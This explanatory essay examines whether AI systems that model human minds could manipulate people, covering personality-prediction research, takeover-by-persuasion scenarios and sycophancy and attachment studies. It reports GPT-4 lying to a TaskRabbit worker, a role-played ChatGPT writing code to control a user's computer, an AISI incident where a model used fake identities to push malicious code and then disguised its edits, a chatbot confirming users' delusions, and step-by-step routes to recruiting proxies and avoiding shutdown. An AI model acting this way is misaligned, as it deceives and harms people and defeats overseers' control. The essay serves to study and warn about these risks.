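# Whether AI systems that understand people better than people do would be dangerous, and what preparedness would require

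## The warning about machines that model human minds

Large language models, such as those behind OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude, are computer programs that produce text one piece at a time. Developers train them on enormous collections of writing, and people use them to draft letters, write software, study and talk about their troubles. Models can do much of this work better if they have some understanding of the user. Theory of mind is psychologists' term for the ability to work out what someone else believes, wants, intends or feels. Researchers disagree about how much of this ability language models have, how far it will grow, and what it would allow the models or their owners to do to people.

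Michal Kosinski, a psychologist at Stanford's Graduate School of Business, gave a well-known warning that Steven Levy reported in WIRED in autumn 2024. Kosinski reasons that people's words come out of their minds, so a program that predicts a person's next word has to model that person's mind. By his reasoning, companies that set out to build language tools also ended up training a model of minds. He warned that society is not prepared for machines that understand how people think, especially if they come to understand people better than people do. He compared such a model with a sociopath who can put on any personality. Unlike most people, who are stuck with roughly one character, a model can be a warm friend to one user and a stern coach to the next.

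Kosinski worries about what can be called a person model, meaning whatever a system has learned that lets it predict what people in general, or one particular person, will think, want or do.

### From the next word to the mind behind it

In training, the program takes in a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. In symbols, it estimates p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁), the probability of the next token given all the earlier ones. A training procedure then adjusts the program's internal numbers so that the token the author wrote would have received a slightly higher probability. Developers repeat this an enormous number of times.

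Some words can be predicted from grammar alone, but others require knowledge of the world. *Making Sense of Modern Artificial Intelligence*, a set of lecture slides (Kosinski, 2025), gives the example of a driver who leaves Munich and an hour later crosses the border into a country whose name is left blank. Filling in "Austria" requires knowing geography. In the next example, Sam hates oats and has to eat some. The missing words are "disgusted" for Sam and "empathetic" for his mother, feelings that nobody in the story has mentioned.

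Beliefs matter in the same way. A program might have to fill in the blank in this sentence: "Sail west for long enough," said Tom, who thinks the Earth is flat, "and you will fall off the ___." To predict the missing word, "edge", the program has to use what Tom believes about the Earth's shape, because the true shape gives no reason to choose that word.

Kosinski concludes from such cases that language models are "in essence, models of the human mind" (quoted in Dolan, 2025, *Stanford scientist discovers that AI has developed an uncanny human-like ability*). Modelling a mind would help a program predict words, but training won't necessarily produce such a model, since a simpler trick may work nearly as well. Kosinski partly agrees. In an interview for the Danish podcast Techtopia, *Har vi allerede bevidst AI?*, he compared some of what models do to a child recalling that seven times seven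 is 49 without counting. He thinks models surely use such tricks to some extent, as people do, but that at some point tricks become an unlikely explanation for everything the models can do.

Researchers can check this by looking inside a program. *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) does so with a small language model trained on 10,000 generated articles from an imaginary encyclopedia, each containing ten statements. Some of the encyclopedia's writers believe one set of statements, A, some believe a different set, B, and a third group believes everything in both, including the contradictions. Each article has a single writer, and nothing in it identifies the writer's group.

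The encyclopedia as a whole contradicts itself, but the articles by A and B authors do not. Guessing who is writing therefore helps predict the next statement, and the model learned to do this. A simple statistical readout of its internal state at the fifth token of an article recovered the author's group with 98% accuracy. When Andreas set the model's starting state to the average for A articles, it produced A-type text 89% of the time. So the model had formed a representation of the author that nobody had asked for, and this representation steered what it wrote.

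Andreas describes a similar result with real text, which is harder to model than a toy world. In 2017, a team led by Alec Radford trained a language model on 82 million Amazon product reviews without showing it the star ratings. A single unit inside the model tracked whether a reviewer was pleased, and it predicted with 92% accuracy whether film reviews on another site were positive or negative. When the researchers fixed that unit at its highest or lowest value, the model wrote glowing or hostile reviews accordingly.

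Andreas claims less than Kosinski. In his account, models sometimes infer "approximate, partial representations" of the beliefs, desires and intentions of whoever produced a text, or of people mentioned in it. His examples come from models that are now very old. In one sample, the narrator says she never ate grilled cheese before her mother died, then two sentences later says her mother always made it for her when she was a child. Current models rarely contradict themselves in this way. Andreas also describes a limit that still applies: the training text holds no direct evidence of what went on in anyone's head. A model learns about minds only through what people write, and people write down some of their thoughts much more readily than others.

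The encyclopedia also helps explain the sociopath comparison. Andreas's model held no view about A or B, but it could write like a believer in either, depending on its internal state. A model trained on the writing of millions of people has many more characters to draw on. The comparison suggests more than Kosinski has claimed, though, because a sociopath wants things for himself. In Gilson's (2023) interview for Stanford, *Are A.I. Text Generators Thinking Like Humans*, Kosinski said he did not claim that ChatGPT was conscious or had goals, only that it was "great at role-playing".

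### What the Facebook studies measured

Kosinski had been worrying about machines that read people for more than a decade before the WIRED article. His early work used Facebook Likes, which publicly recorded the pages, bands and brands a user had clicked to approve of. In *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior* (2013), he and his colleagues studied the Likes of over 58,000 volunteers who had also filled in questionnaires and psychological tests. They reduced the Likes to a smaller number of patterns, then used standard regression to predict each person's traits. According to the abstract for a talk on the study at the Data Science Lab, the method told gay from straight men in 88% of cases, Black from white Americans in 95%, and Democrats from Republicans in 85%.

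Personality was harder to predict. *Toward Psychoinformatics*, a review of computer methods in psychology, reports that the study's correlations between predicted and measured personality ranged from 0.29 to 0.43, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect match. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common, so a correlation of 0.40 leaves 84% of the variation in measured personality unexplained.

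Two years later, *Computer-based personality judgments are more accurate than those made by humans* (2015) made headlines. Wu Youyou, Kosinski and David Stillwell compared a computer's judgments with those of people who knew the subject, using 86,220 volunteers who had each completed a 100-item personality questionnaire. The computer needed ten Likes to beat a work colleague, according to the University of Cambridge's press release, *Facebook's Infection*. It needed 70 to beat a friend or flatmate, 150 a parent or sibling, and 300 a husband or wife. The average user had about 227 Likes at the time, enough for the computer to beat a parent or sibling but not a spouse.

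"Beat" here means coming closer to the volunteers' own questionnaire scores on five broad traits, such as extraversion. The computer's predictions correlated with those scores at 0.56 and the judgements of Facebook friends at 0.49, which means the predictions accounted for 31% of the variation in the scores and the friends' judgements for 24%.

*The Accuracy of Personality Judgment*, a W. W. Norton textbook chapter, converts correlations into how often a judgment is right, which makes this gap easier to picture. People who judge a stranger on certain traits are right about 65 times in 100, compared with 50 for coin-flipping. The same conversion gives about 75 for the Facebook friends and 78 for the computer, so the computer was right about three more times in 100. The stranger figure comes from other studies with other traits, so it is only roughly comparable with the other two.

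The comparison also gave the computer an advantage. The researchers had trained it on other volunteers' completed questionnaires, so it had learned to predict how people describe themselves, and its accuracy was judged against those descriptions. The friends answered ten questions about what someone they knew was like. A friend who recognized that a volunteer's view of himself was too flattering would have been scored as less accurate.

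This is also why the study's main result cannot show that a machine knows people better than they know themselves. The scoring treats each person's own answers as correct, so the computer is marked wrong wherever it disagrees and can at best match the person. Psychologists score this way because, in the words of W. W. Norton's *Personality Data*, "the world's best expert about your personality is very probably you".

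A different test could overturn it. This test compares how well the computer and people predict something outside the questionnaire, such as whether a person takes drugs. Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell ran it too. Their computer predicted life outcomes such as substance use, political attitudes and physical health better than the human judges did, and it predicted some of them better than the volunteers' own personality scores did. This result gets much less attention than the finding about 300 Likes, though it bears more directly on the warning. Still, it shows only that Likes can contain information that five personality scores leave out. It doesn't show that the computer knew the volunteers better than they knew themselves, since they presumably knew whether they took drugs.

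### What "understanding people" can mean

The next-word argument and the Facebook studies both seem to show machines understanding people, but they concern different abilities, and a machine may have one without the other. Whether a machine is better at either also depends on whom it is compared with.

Next-word prediction most clearly trains knowledge of how people in general behave, such as that people who hate oats do not enjoy eating them. Nearly everyone knows a lot about this, so outperforming a random stranger would mean little. The meaningful comparison is with an expert, such as a clinical psychologist or someone who has spent thirty years in advertising. People have no special authority on how others behave, because knowing themselves well tells them little about everyone else.

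The Likes studies tested how well a computer model could judge one individual, and the result depends heavily on whom the model is compared with, since it is much easier to outperform a stranger than a spouse. Experts are easier to outperform than one might expect, at least at forecasting how well someone will do. Kosinski pointed out to Techtopia that the total score on a standard test predicts success at school or work better than a human judge does, and calculating that total requires only addition. The hardest comparison to make is with the person being judged, because researchers need a measure of accuracy other than that person's own account.

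Another way of understanding people is to track their thoughts during a conversation, including what someone knows at that moment, what she has just misunderstood, and what she is about to object to. In Kosinski's example, a guest leaves his drink on the table and goes out of the room, and a fly falls into the drink and drowns. Everyone still at the table knows about the fly, and also knows that the guest does not. The Likes program could score a person's extraversion but could not track what that person was thinking at a given moment.

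Language models can model human minds at least to some extent. In a book excerpt in Fortune (2026), the writer Robert Wright describes an early test of OpenAI's GPT-4. The model had to hire a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs, to solve the picture puzzles that websites use to keep robots out. When the researchers prompted it to reveal its reasoning, it wrote, "I should not reveal that I am a robot," and planned to invent an excuse. Wright observes that this required some idea of how the worker would react to the truth. That idea didn't have to be very good, since almost any adult would have guessed the same.

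Kosinski rates the models higher than that. Citing his own experiment with false-belief tasks, which require predicting what a character with a false belief will do, he told Techtopia that recent models track the minds of story characters at a human or even superhuman level. Story characters are much simpler than real people, however, and everything relevant about them is already on the page. With a real person, the comparison also depends on the question asked. A machine can hardly know better than she does what she is thinking now, but it might predict better than she can whether she will change her mind by the weekend.

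### Five claims in one warning

Kosinski's warning runs several steps together. Set out separately, they are:

1. Language models contain person models.
2. These person models will become better than the ones people have of each other.
3. Understanding people better gives a system more influence over them.
4. Someone, or the system itself, will use that influence to do harm.
5. Society lacks the defences to prevent this.

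The first claim is the best supported, at least in Andreas's modest version. Kosinski bases the second on how algorithms have performed against human judges and how quickly models improve. Those comparisons with human judges mostly involve judging individuals from data, so they cannot establish whether a machine will outdo people in conversation.

The third claim introduces the danger, and understanding it requires two definitions. Persuasion means changing what someone believes or does through communication. In its narrow sense, it means doing so with reasons the person can inspect. Manipulation is influence that works by deceiving people or exploiting their weaknesses rather than through their judgement. GPT-4's excuse to the TaskRabbit worker was manipulation. A tutor who notices where a pupil has gone wrong and finds a clearer explanation is persuading in the narrow sense, and needs a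 good person model to do it.

Kosinski usually draws a different line, between influence that leaves a person better off and influence that leaves them worse off. He told Techtopia that the better he knows someone's personality, the better he can influence that person, and that he could use this to get people to eat well or to vote for a candidate who is bad for them. The two distinctions don't always match. An advertisement that frightens a man into a healthy diet with invented statistics manipulates him for his own good, and an honest argument can talk a voter into a poor choice. The distinctions also call for different remedies, since a rule against deception would prohibit the advertisement but not the honest argument.

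As evidence that influence will grow, Kosinski contrasts language models with Cambridge Analytica, the consultancy that used Facebook data to target American voters in 2016. By his account, it had personality profiles of voters but only a few hundred messages to send them. A language model can hold a separate conversation with each voter, infer their traits from what they write, and adjust its words as it goes. Personalisation means fitting a message to what the sender knows or infers about its recipient. Kosinski describes how it could become much finer, but he doesn't show that finer personalisation changes more votes.

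His contrast also suggests that the third claim depends less on the second than the warning implies. A program that understood people no better than a competent salesman does might still have a great deal of influence if it could talk to every voter in a country at once.

On the fourth claim, Kosinski has named several possible culprits, most obviously campaigns and sellers. He also worries about the few companies that control the models, because people who get most of their information through a model depend on its operator to pass it on faithfully. In 2023 he pointed to the models themselves. He had asked ChatGPT to play a person trapped inside a machine and offered to help it escape. Gilson reports that the model asked for information that would give it some control over Kosinski's computer, and spent the next half hour writing code to gain that control. Kosinski announced "a novel threat: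 AI taking control of people and their computers" in a post that drew more than 18 million views. He worried that a model might do damage out of indifference: "It doesn't particularly care about us at all." The episode shows how readily the model took up a role and how soon it was directing the conversation. But it is weak evidence about what a model would do unprompted, because Kosinski had supplied both the role and the idea of escaping.

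His view of the fifth claim has changed. In 2015, according to the University of Cambridge release, he hoped that lawmakers and companies would give users full control over their digital footprints. Ten years later he told Techtopia that such control can backfire. He said Cambridge Analytica had paid 200,000 Americans four dollars each for their data and also got the data of all their Facebook friends, without the friends' knowledge. He now thinks the loss of privacy is largely unavoidable and has mostly happened already. He thinks language models make matters worse because they can assess a person from the conversation itself, without a stored profile.

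He recommends preparing for life without much privacy. The podcast Keen On America, which interviewed him in Munich, summarises his position as building social and legal systems that make invasions of privacy less dangerous. This is more an aim than a plan, but it might mean laws like those against discrimination. A privacy law tries to stop an employer from finding out that a worker is gay, while a discrimination law forbids the employer to sack him for it even if the employer does find out.

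The approach fits manipulation less well. A worker who loses his job knows it and can go to court, but someone whom a chatbot has steered towards a purchase or a candidate may think the choice was her own, and then nobody complains. Kosinski's other proposal addresses part of this problem. He told Dolan that psychologists are well placed to detect new mental abilities in AI systems as they emerge, which would give society time to adapt. Such tests could show what a model is able to do to people, but a user would still not know during a conversation whether the model was manipulating her.

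## The case that social skill could let AI systems take power

Kosinski's warning leaves open who would use a machine's influence over people, and what for. Some AI safety researchers fear that a misaligned AI system, one that pursues aims its makers and users did not intend, could use that influence to take power for itself. Such a system might be unable to guard a building or run a power station, but it might not have to if it could talk people into doing it.

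In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom listed social manipulation among six "superpowers" that a very advanced AI might have. He thought the AI could use it to recruit human supporters, or to persuade a gatekeeper to let it out if its makers had sealed it off from the world.

Bostrom imagined an AI far more skilled than people, but Beth Barnes (2021) argued in *Risks from AI persuasion* that much less skill might be enough. On evolutionary grounds, Barnes did not expect people to change their behaviour in important ways after a short exchange with someone they had no reason to trust. But friends and partners probably influence people's views far more than strangers do, and persuaders have never had enough time for each person. An AI system has that time, so it could have a very large effect without exceptional skill.

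Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, predicted in October 2023 that superhuman persuasion would come well before superhuman general intelligence. Superhuman persuasion here means influence clearly beyond that of the best human persuaders. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, expects it too. In an interview covered in TechRadar's *AI pioneer warns that machines are better at emotional manipulation*, he said that AI systems will be "better at emotionally manipulating people" than other people are. He reasons, much as Kosinski does, that people manipulate each other a great deal in writing, so a model that learns to predict their writing learns how they do it. Field (2026) reported in *'Sock puppets'* that in November 2026, at the Toronto lectures named after Hinton, he and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano both warned that time to solve the alignment problem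 is running short.

### Better than the best politicians

The most developed recent version of the argument is *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion* (Linch, 2026), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. Linch argues that AI systems already persuade about as well as people do, could become much better than the best humans, and are reasonably likely to do so soon. In Linch's view, many of the earliest and most probable routes to an AI takeover rely on this ability. Superhuman persuasion could also be catastrophic without a takeover, for instance by spreading false beliefs just when people have to make good decisions about AI. Linch concludes that people should do far more to prevent and counteract it, and thinks that too many AI safety researchers treat persuasion as one risk among many.

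Linch uses "persuasion" broadly, to include most of what section one called manipulation. The term covers lying, emotional pressure, and true statements chosen to mislead, and it applies to changing what people feel, notice or want as well as what they believe. It also covers sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, which can result from training without the model planning it. Linch excludes crude threats, such as a robot pointing a gun, and plain bribery.

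Some of the methods on this list need no lies at all. One comes from game theory, and the economists Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow illustrate it with a prosecutor and a judge. The judge thinks a defendant has a 30% chance of being guilty and will convict if that chance reaches 50%. Without more evidence, the judge acquits everyone. The prosecutor may choose which investigation to run but has to report the result truthfully. He chooses one that always points to guilt when the defendant is guilty, and also does so for three out of seven innocent defendants. The chance that it points to guilt is then

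0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.6

Half of that 0.6 comes from guilty defendants, which is just enough for the judge to convict, so the judge convicts 60% of defendants while knowing that only 30% are guilty. Nobody has lied. But the prosecutor had to know how sure this judge needed to be before designing the investigation, and a good person model would supply that kind of knowledge.

Linch sorts persuaders into rough tiers. The lowest is the median human, and the next is the median professional doing their own job, such as a salesperson making a sale. The third is the peak human level, such as Bill Clinton in a face-to-face political discussion or Zhou Enlai, communist China's first premier, in diplomacy. A superhuman persuader would be meaningfully better than people at that peak in several important respects.

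A socially skilled AI system would not need hypnosis or irresistible arguments to take power. This makes the claim much easier to believe, since strangers rarely talk anyone into anything drastic in ten minutes, but large numbers of people have followed gifted politicians and founders of religions. The claim is also hard to test, because no benchmark measures whether a system is better at diplomacy than Zhou Enlai. Linch estimates that mid-2026 systems fall between the median human and the median professional in real-world settings, which would leave them far below that level. Linch's October essay, *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (2026), gives a similar estimate.

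### How influence could turn into power

*Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) describes a scenario in which an AI system that cannot yet act in the world on its own convinces people to act for it. Human plotters have always needed help too. A general who wants to overthrow a government needs soldiers to obey him and officials to go along with it. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* warns that a few senior people in a government or AI company could get exclusive access to superhuman persuasion and use it to build up their own power. The steps below would work for these people as well as for a misaligned system.

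*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, a post on LessWrong, a forum where people debate AI risk, proposes that an AI could back many human proxies at once and put more effort into those who make progress. The heads of AI companies would be obvious first targets. They tend to expect AI to turn out well, and like most people they think highly of what they helped make. Whoever controlled such a company could also hide spyware in the code its models write for customers. Understanding people better would help the AI a great deal in choosing proxies, because it has to work out who is ambitious, who has a grievance and who would report the approach.

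In *Persuasion as Market Making*, Binder (2026) argues that the easiest way to persuade someone is to find an action that really is in their interests and show them the evidence. An AI could be superhumanly good at finding actions that benefit both the other person and itself. Every such deal could be honest. For example, an official might get a faster department and a promotion, while the AI gets access to one more database. The danger would be the deals' combined effect, which none of the people involved had agreed to.

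Finding these deals requires knowing what a person wants, so a model of that person would help here too. One reader of the LessWrong post suggested that a system able to simulate someone accurately could test arguments on the simulation and keep the ones that worked. Another reader doubted that arguments explain the most extreme cases. Charles Manson controlled his followers with drugs and power games, and changed what they valued. A system that could predict someone's reply to every argument might still not be able to do that.

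An AI system could also gain power by changing what people expect of each other. Linch gives the example of a general who comes to believe that all the other generals support a coup. Suppose there are ten generals, and each will join only if he expects at least six of the others to join. While they all expect the others to stay loyal, none of them joins. But if a false rumour convinces them all that the others will join, they all join and the rumour becomes true, even though none of them has changed his mind about the government.

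The system would need to know what each general thinks the others think, which is a harder theory-of-mind problem than knowing what each one wants. It would also have to stop the generals from comparing notes, since a few frank phone calls could end the plot. This would be easier if all ten relied on the same AI system for their messages and briefings.

The last step, avoiding shutdown, may need less insight into individuals. Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, said in his Toronto lectures that a system working against a company or government could recruit human allies and turn people with conflicting goals against each other (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*). If the government then tried to shut it down, the public might not know whether the AI had caused the trouble or whether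 the government or tech companies were abusing AI. The system could avoid shutdown by prolonging that dispute enough to keep anyone from acting.

In *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, a friend of the author objects that power is a competitive market and that people, unlike software, adapt and push back when they see something strange happening. The author replies that Lenin, Hitler and Napoleon all took over countries anyway. Lenin failed for years until war gave him his chance, and an AI could also wait for a crisis. Most people with such ambitions fail, so the author suggests the AI would back many proxies.

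That solution makes exposure more likely. If each approach to a proxy has a 2% chance of being exposed, and the risks are independent, fifty approaches have a 64% chance of at least one exposure (1 − 0.98⁵⁰). A single exposure might not stop the system, but it would alert the people who could. Honest deals like Binder's would be safer for the system because they leave little to expose.

Another reader asked what the AI would do once it had power, if it still needed people to keep civilisation running. The answer in the thread was that it would convince everyone that AI was safe, speed up the building of robots that could replace human workers, and then take over. So the persuasion would have to last for years, through every inspection and change of government.

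### A model that invented its own supporters

In July 2026 a model tried to manipulate a real person in one of these ways. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had given Anthropic's Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in which it had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The model had internet access, and the developer's misuse filters were turned off. AISI's *Incident Report* describes how the model instead tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the model edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

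The incident is good evidence that a model can be willing to deceive people, since nobody had told it to. Mythos 5 went beyond the limits of the exercise in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). What the model thought it was doing is less clear. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues replayed the situation in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the exercise, but it also often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. AISI adds that the task was hard, and that in some runs a faulty prompt led the model to believe it could not solve the task within the rules. But the model sometimes broke the rules even when it had everything it needed.

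The incident doesn't show unusual insight into people. As in Linch's story of the generals, the model was trying to change what one person thought others believed, but it did so with fake accounts that backed each other up, a very old internet trick. The attempt failed, though AISI warns that in several cases human vigilance was the only obstacle.

### Would officials need persuading at all?

The maintainer had no reason to trust the strangers pressing him, but *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, a LessWrong post from early 2026, considers an AI system that people have good reason to trust. The author assumes that AI systems do every kind of remote work better than people and speed up AI research a hundredfold.

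In the post's main example, such a system tries to convince a busy politician that a longtime adviser is secretly undermining him. It makes the accusation in its usual helpful tone. His chief of staff has noticed that the adviser is rarely at work. A think tank publishes a report, made up by the AI, supposedly showing that the adviser's foreign policy ideas have consistently been wrong. The politician also gets angry emails from voters, some of them fake. When he asks for the case against the accusation, the AI gives him the weakest counterarguments it can find. He remembers that he once ignored its advice on an infrastructure bill and his state then spent $40 million on emergency repairs, so this time he believes it.

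The author thinks an AI would only need people to accept something a little outside what they would normally believe, and the post answers three reasons to think they wouldn't. The author does not think an AI could convince people that 1 + 1 = 3.

Governments might be slow to adopt AI, but in January 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced that the Pentagon would soon have leading AI models on all its networks. People might also be too stubborn to persuade, but the author replies that they tend to believe sources that have been right before, and whatever their colleagues and the authorities believe, and that a very capable AI would benefit from all of these tendencies. It would also know which kinds of evidence had convinced a particular politician in the past. It would need a person model for this, but that is only one of its several advantages.

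The remaining objection is that someone would expose the lie. The author answers that people often keep false beliefs while others try to correct them, as tobacco executives did about smoking. That example is weaker than it looks, because the executives made money from their belief, whereas the politician gains nothing by wrongly distrusting a good adviser. The author's other points are stronger. An AI that summarises everything the politician reads can leave out the correction, and a rival AI might be unwilling or unable to expose the lie. A politician who stopped trusting AI altogether would work more slowly than competitors who still trusted it.

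A reader commenting on the post gave a British example in which nobody was trying to deceive. Police banned Israeli fans from a football match based partly on evidence that an AI had made up, including an earlier visit to Britain that their team never made. The error came out, and the local police chief resigned, only after the police had acted on it.

One commenter thought "persuasion" was a misleading name for the problem in the post, and that the real problem is how to make AI advisers that deserve trust. Political leaders already depend on technical advisers who exaggerate the threats in their own field or have political biases. These advisers have a good deal of influence but have not brought down democracies. The commenter expected AI to be similar unless events moved so fast that leaders could no longer follow them and had to defer to their advisers on nearly everything.

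The author replied that human advisers have usually reached only a few decision-makers, who still did most of the thinking themselves. An AI could advise nearly everyone in a government, and also choose and summarise what they read. But the author conceded that the AI might not need to be very skilled at persuasion. The commenter agreed that leaders would be strongly tempted to defer to systems as capable as the post assumes, but still found it odd to call that persuasion.

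The commenter seems right about the name, which matters for Kosinski's warning. An AI could earn a politician's trust by being right about bridges and budgets while knowing very little about the politician. It would need to understand him well mainly when it used that trust, to judge which lie he would believe. So a system could be dangerous in government without understanding people better than people do, and a test of how well it changes strangers' minds in a short chat would probably fail to detect this danger.

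### Which ability comes first

Social skill matters most to a takeover if AI systems gain it while they still depend on people. *AI-Enabled Coups* points out that leaders who could replace their staff and soldiers with loyal AI systems would no longer need to win supporters. A misaligned system that could run its own factories and defences would not need supporters either.

Altman expected persuasion to come early, but a reader of *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* argued that AI should overtake the best mathematicians long before it overtakes the best persuaders. The reader's reason was that skill at persuasion has affected how many children people have for a very long time, so evolution has probably improved it far more than mathematical ability. The same reader noted that AI systems can learn persuasion by trial and error, but that it takes a long time to find out whether an attempt has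 worked, whereas a proof can be checked straight away.

Linch has moved towards this view. Most of the December essay was written before METR, a group that evaluates AI models, published a report in November 2026 on how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic. Linch still thinks much of the analysis points in the right direction, but now thinks superhuman persuasion is somewhat less likely to arrive before fully automated AI research. Linch also leans towards seeing a pause in AI development as the bigger priority. Automated research could quickly give a system other ways to gain power, which would make persuasion less central than the essay claims. Persuasion would still matter inside the AI companies, whose staff would have to decide how far to trust research they could no longer fully check.

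## The case that flattery and attachment are the nearer danger

Taking power through persuasion would require an AI system with aims of its own and the skill to pick the right general or chief executive to persuade. Some researchers worry more about an ordinary kind of harm that has already begun. They think months of agreeable conversation are more likely to harm people than one brilliant argument, and that this can happen without anyone planning it. A chatbot trained to win approval or keep people coming back might encourage a user in a bad decision, even if it understands that user poorly.

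Sycophancy can distort what a user believes. Attachment, an emotional bond that makes losing access to an AI system unpleasant, can make the user reluctant to leave. The usual tests of persuasion would miss both. The AI Security Institute's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) reports that AI systems can outperform human experts at changing people's views in short text conversations, but such conversations cannot reveal effects that build up over weeks. The institute's Anna Gausen therefore counts relationship-seeking as a separate ability, alongside persuasion and deception, according to a talk summary in *Measuring AI Systems’ Ability to Influence Humans* (2025).

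### How approval turns into flattery

A model that has only learned to predict text can write like almost anyone, so developers have to teach it to behave like a helpful assistant. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, outline how developers have usually done this. People read different answers to the same request and pick the one they prefer. The developers train a second program, the preference model, to predict these choices. It gives every answer a score, r, and in the standard version the chance that people pick answer A over answer B is

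1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

The developers then adjust the assistant so that its answers get higher scores.

Suppose people show the assistant mediocre poems. It could praise a poem, or it could point out that the second verse drags. If raters pick the praise 55% of the time, praise scores 0.2 higher than criticism. Training pushes the assistant towards the higher-scoring answer, but also penalises it for straying too far from how it wrote before. The best compromise multiplies the odds of praise over criticism by e^(0.2/β), where β is the strength of the penalty. If β is 0.1, the odds go up about 7.4 times. An assistant that used to praise half of all mediocre poems would now praise 88% of them, even though raters preferred praise only 55% of the time.

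No one checks at any stage whether the praise was good for the poet. The praise also requires no information about this particular poet. The preference model is a person model of sorts, since it predicts what people want, but it can be a very crude one that captures only that people in general like praise.

Developers now use other methods, such as training on examples that fit a set of written principles, but Sharma and colleagues say that human feedback is still central. They also tested a preference model that its developers had explicitly trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, but it sometimes favoured the answer more likely to undermine the user's judgement.

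### Agreement in everyday use

The same researchers, two of them at Anthropic, looked at how often this happens in practice. They had Claude sort 1.5 million of its conversations with users from one week in December 2025, using software that hid users' words from the team. They were looking for conversations that might leave users believing something false, adopting moral judgements that were not their own, or acting against their own values.

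Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which Claude confirmed a delusion or made up information, occurred in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, 100 million chatbot conversations a day would include 76,000 such cases. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried at least a moderate risk of one of these effects, compared with under 1% of those about software development.

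When Claude helped to distort someone's view of reality, it mostly did so by agreeing with them, and rarely by inventing things. Some users suspected that relatives, colleagues or intelligence agencies were watching them, and asked whether they were crazy. Claude answered with phrases such as "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN". The users treated each answer as proof and came back with a larger conspiracy. This took no cunning, because the users supplied the story and Claude only had to agree.

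Other users asked Claude what to text a partner or relative and sent its words unchanged. Some regretted it immediately, saying things like "it wasn't me". Users who had come to believe something false mostly expressed no regret, even though some had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators. The researchers found signs of such beliefs taking hold in 0.048% of all conversations.

These episodes can build on each other. Sharma and colleagues point out that people who act on a distorted belief may end up in situations that reflect it. For example, a woman who decides, with a chatbot's encouragement, that her sister despises her might send a cold message and get a cold reply. She could then show the chatbot the reply as further evidence.

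Among the conversations that users chose to rate, those with at least a moderate risk got a thumbs-up more often than the rest. So a developer who trained a model on these ratings would teach it to produce more of these risky conversations. The risky share of rated conversations also rose between late 2024 and late 2025, though the researchers don't know why. Different people may have started giving ratings, or users may have come to trust the model more.

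All these figures are rough. Claude's severity ratings came within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but the scale had only four levels, so a case that Claude called moderate might well have been mild. The researchers could see only single conversations, so they would have missed any harm that came to light later and couldn't tell what a user would have believed without Claude.

### Four weeks with a friendly chatbot

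The best evidence on attachment comes from an experiment, which can separate the chatbot's effect on people from differences in who chooses to use one. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial by the AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. The researchers recruited 2,028 British adults who matched the census by age, gender and race, and paid them to talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

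The researchers randomly assigned each person one of five versions of a chatbot, ranging from a cold, formal tool to an effusive friend. To make them, they took Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, and found a direction in its internal numbers that made it behave as if it wanted a relationship. They then added or subtracted different amounts of this direction. When it was added, the chatbot joked, claimed to have feelings and experiences, and took a personal interest in the user. The researchers also randomized whether people talked about their own lives or about UK policy, and whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations.

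Friendliness and flattery proved hard to separate. In preliminary checks, the model scored 37% on standard tests of sycophancy at the coldest setting tested and 89% at the friendliest. The trial itself used a slightly narrower range of settings.

In the first session, people rated the friendly versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points, partly because people had come to find the cold versions more engaging. They never found the friendly versions more helpful than the cold ones.

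Attachment, by contrast, grew. People with a friendly chatbot were about 6 points sadder when each week's conversations ended, and this sadness increased over the month, mostly in the last week, when they were about to lose the chatbot. Human friendships also lose their novelty as the bond deepens, but friends usually come to feel that they understand each other better. In the trial, people felt less understood by the chatbot from week to week, and this decline was faster with the friendly versions.

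At the end, the researchers told participants that the servers would shut down, and let them either finish straight away or spend extra time, for no extra pay, saying goodbye to the chatbot. Among these daily users, 44% said goodbye, compared with about 28% in a parallel study of 1,506 people who had only one conversation. Some of these goodbyes were surely just good manners, as people say "please" and "thank you" to chatbots too, but manners alone would not explain why daily users said goodbye more often.

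The goodbyes are weaker evidence about friendliness. People said goodbye most often to a moderately friendly version, but they also said it often to the coldest one, and the friendly versions overall did not get significantly more goodbyes than the cold ones. The researchers also didn't randomly assign people to the daily study or the single conversation, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

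Psychologists distinguish liking something from wanting it, because a smoker can still crave cigarettes after he stops enjoying them. Kirk and colleagues found that 23% of their participants became sadder about the conversations ending while liking the chatbot less. Discussing personal matters with a friendly version, rather than policy with a cold one, led to one more person showing this pattern for every 11 who did so.

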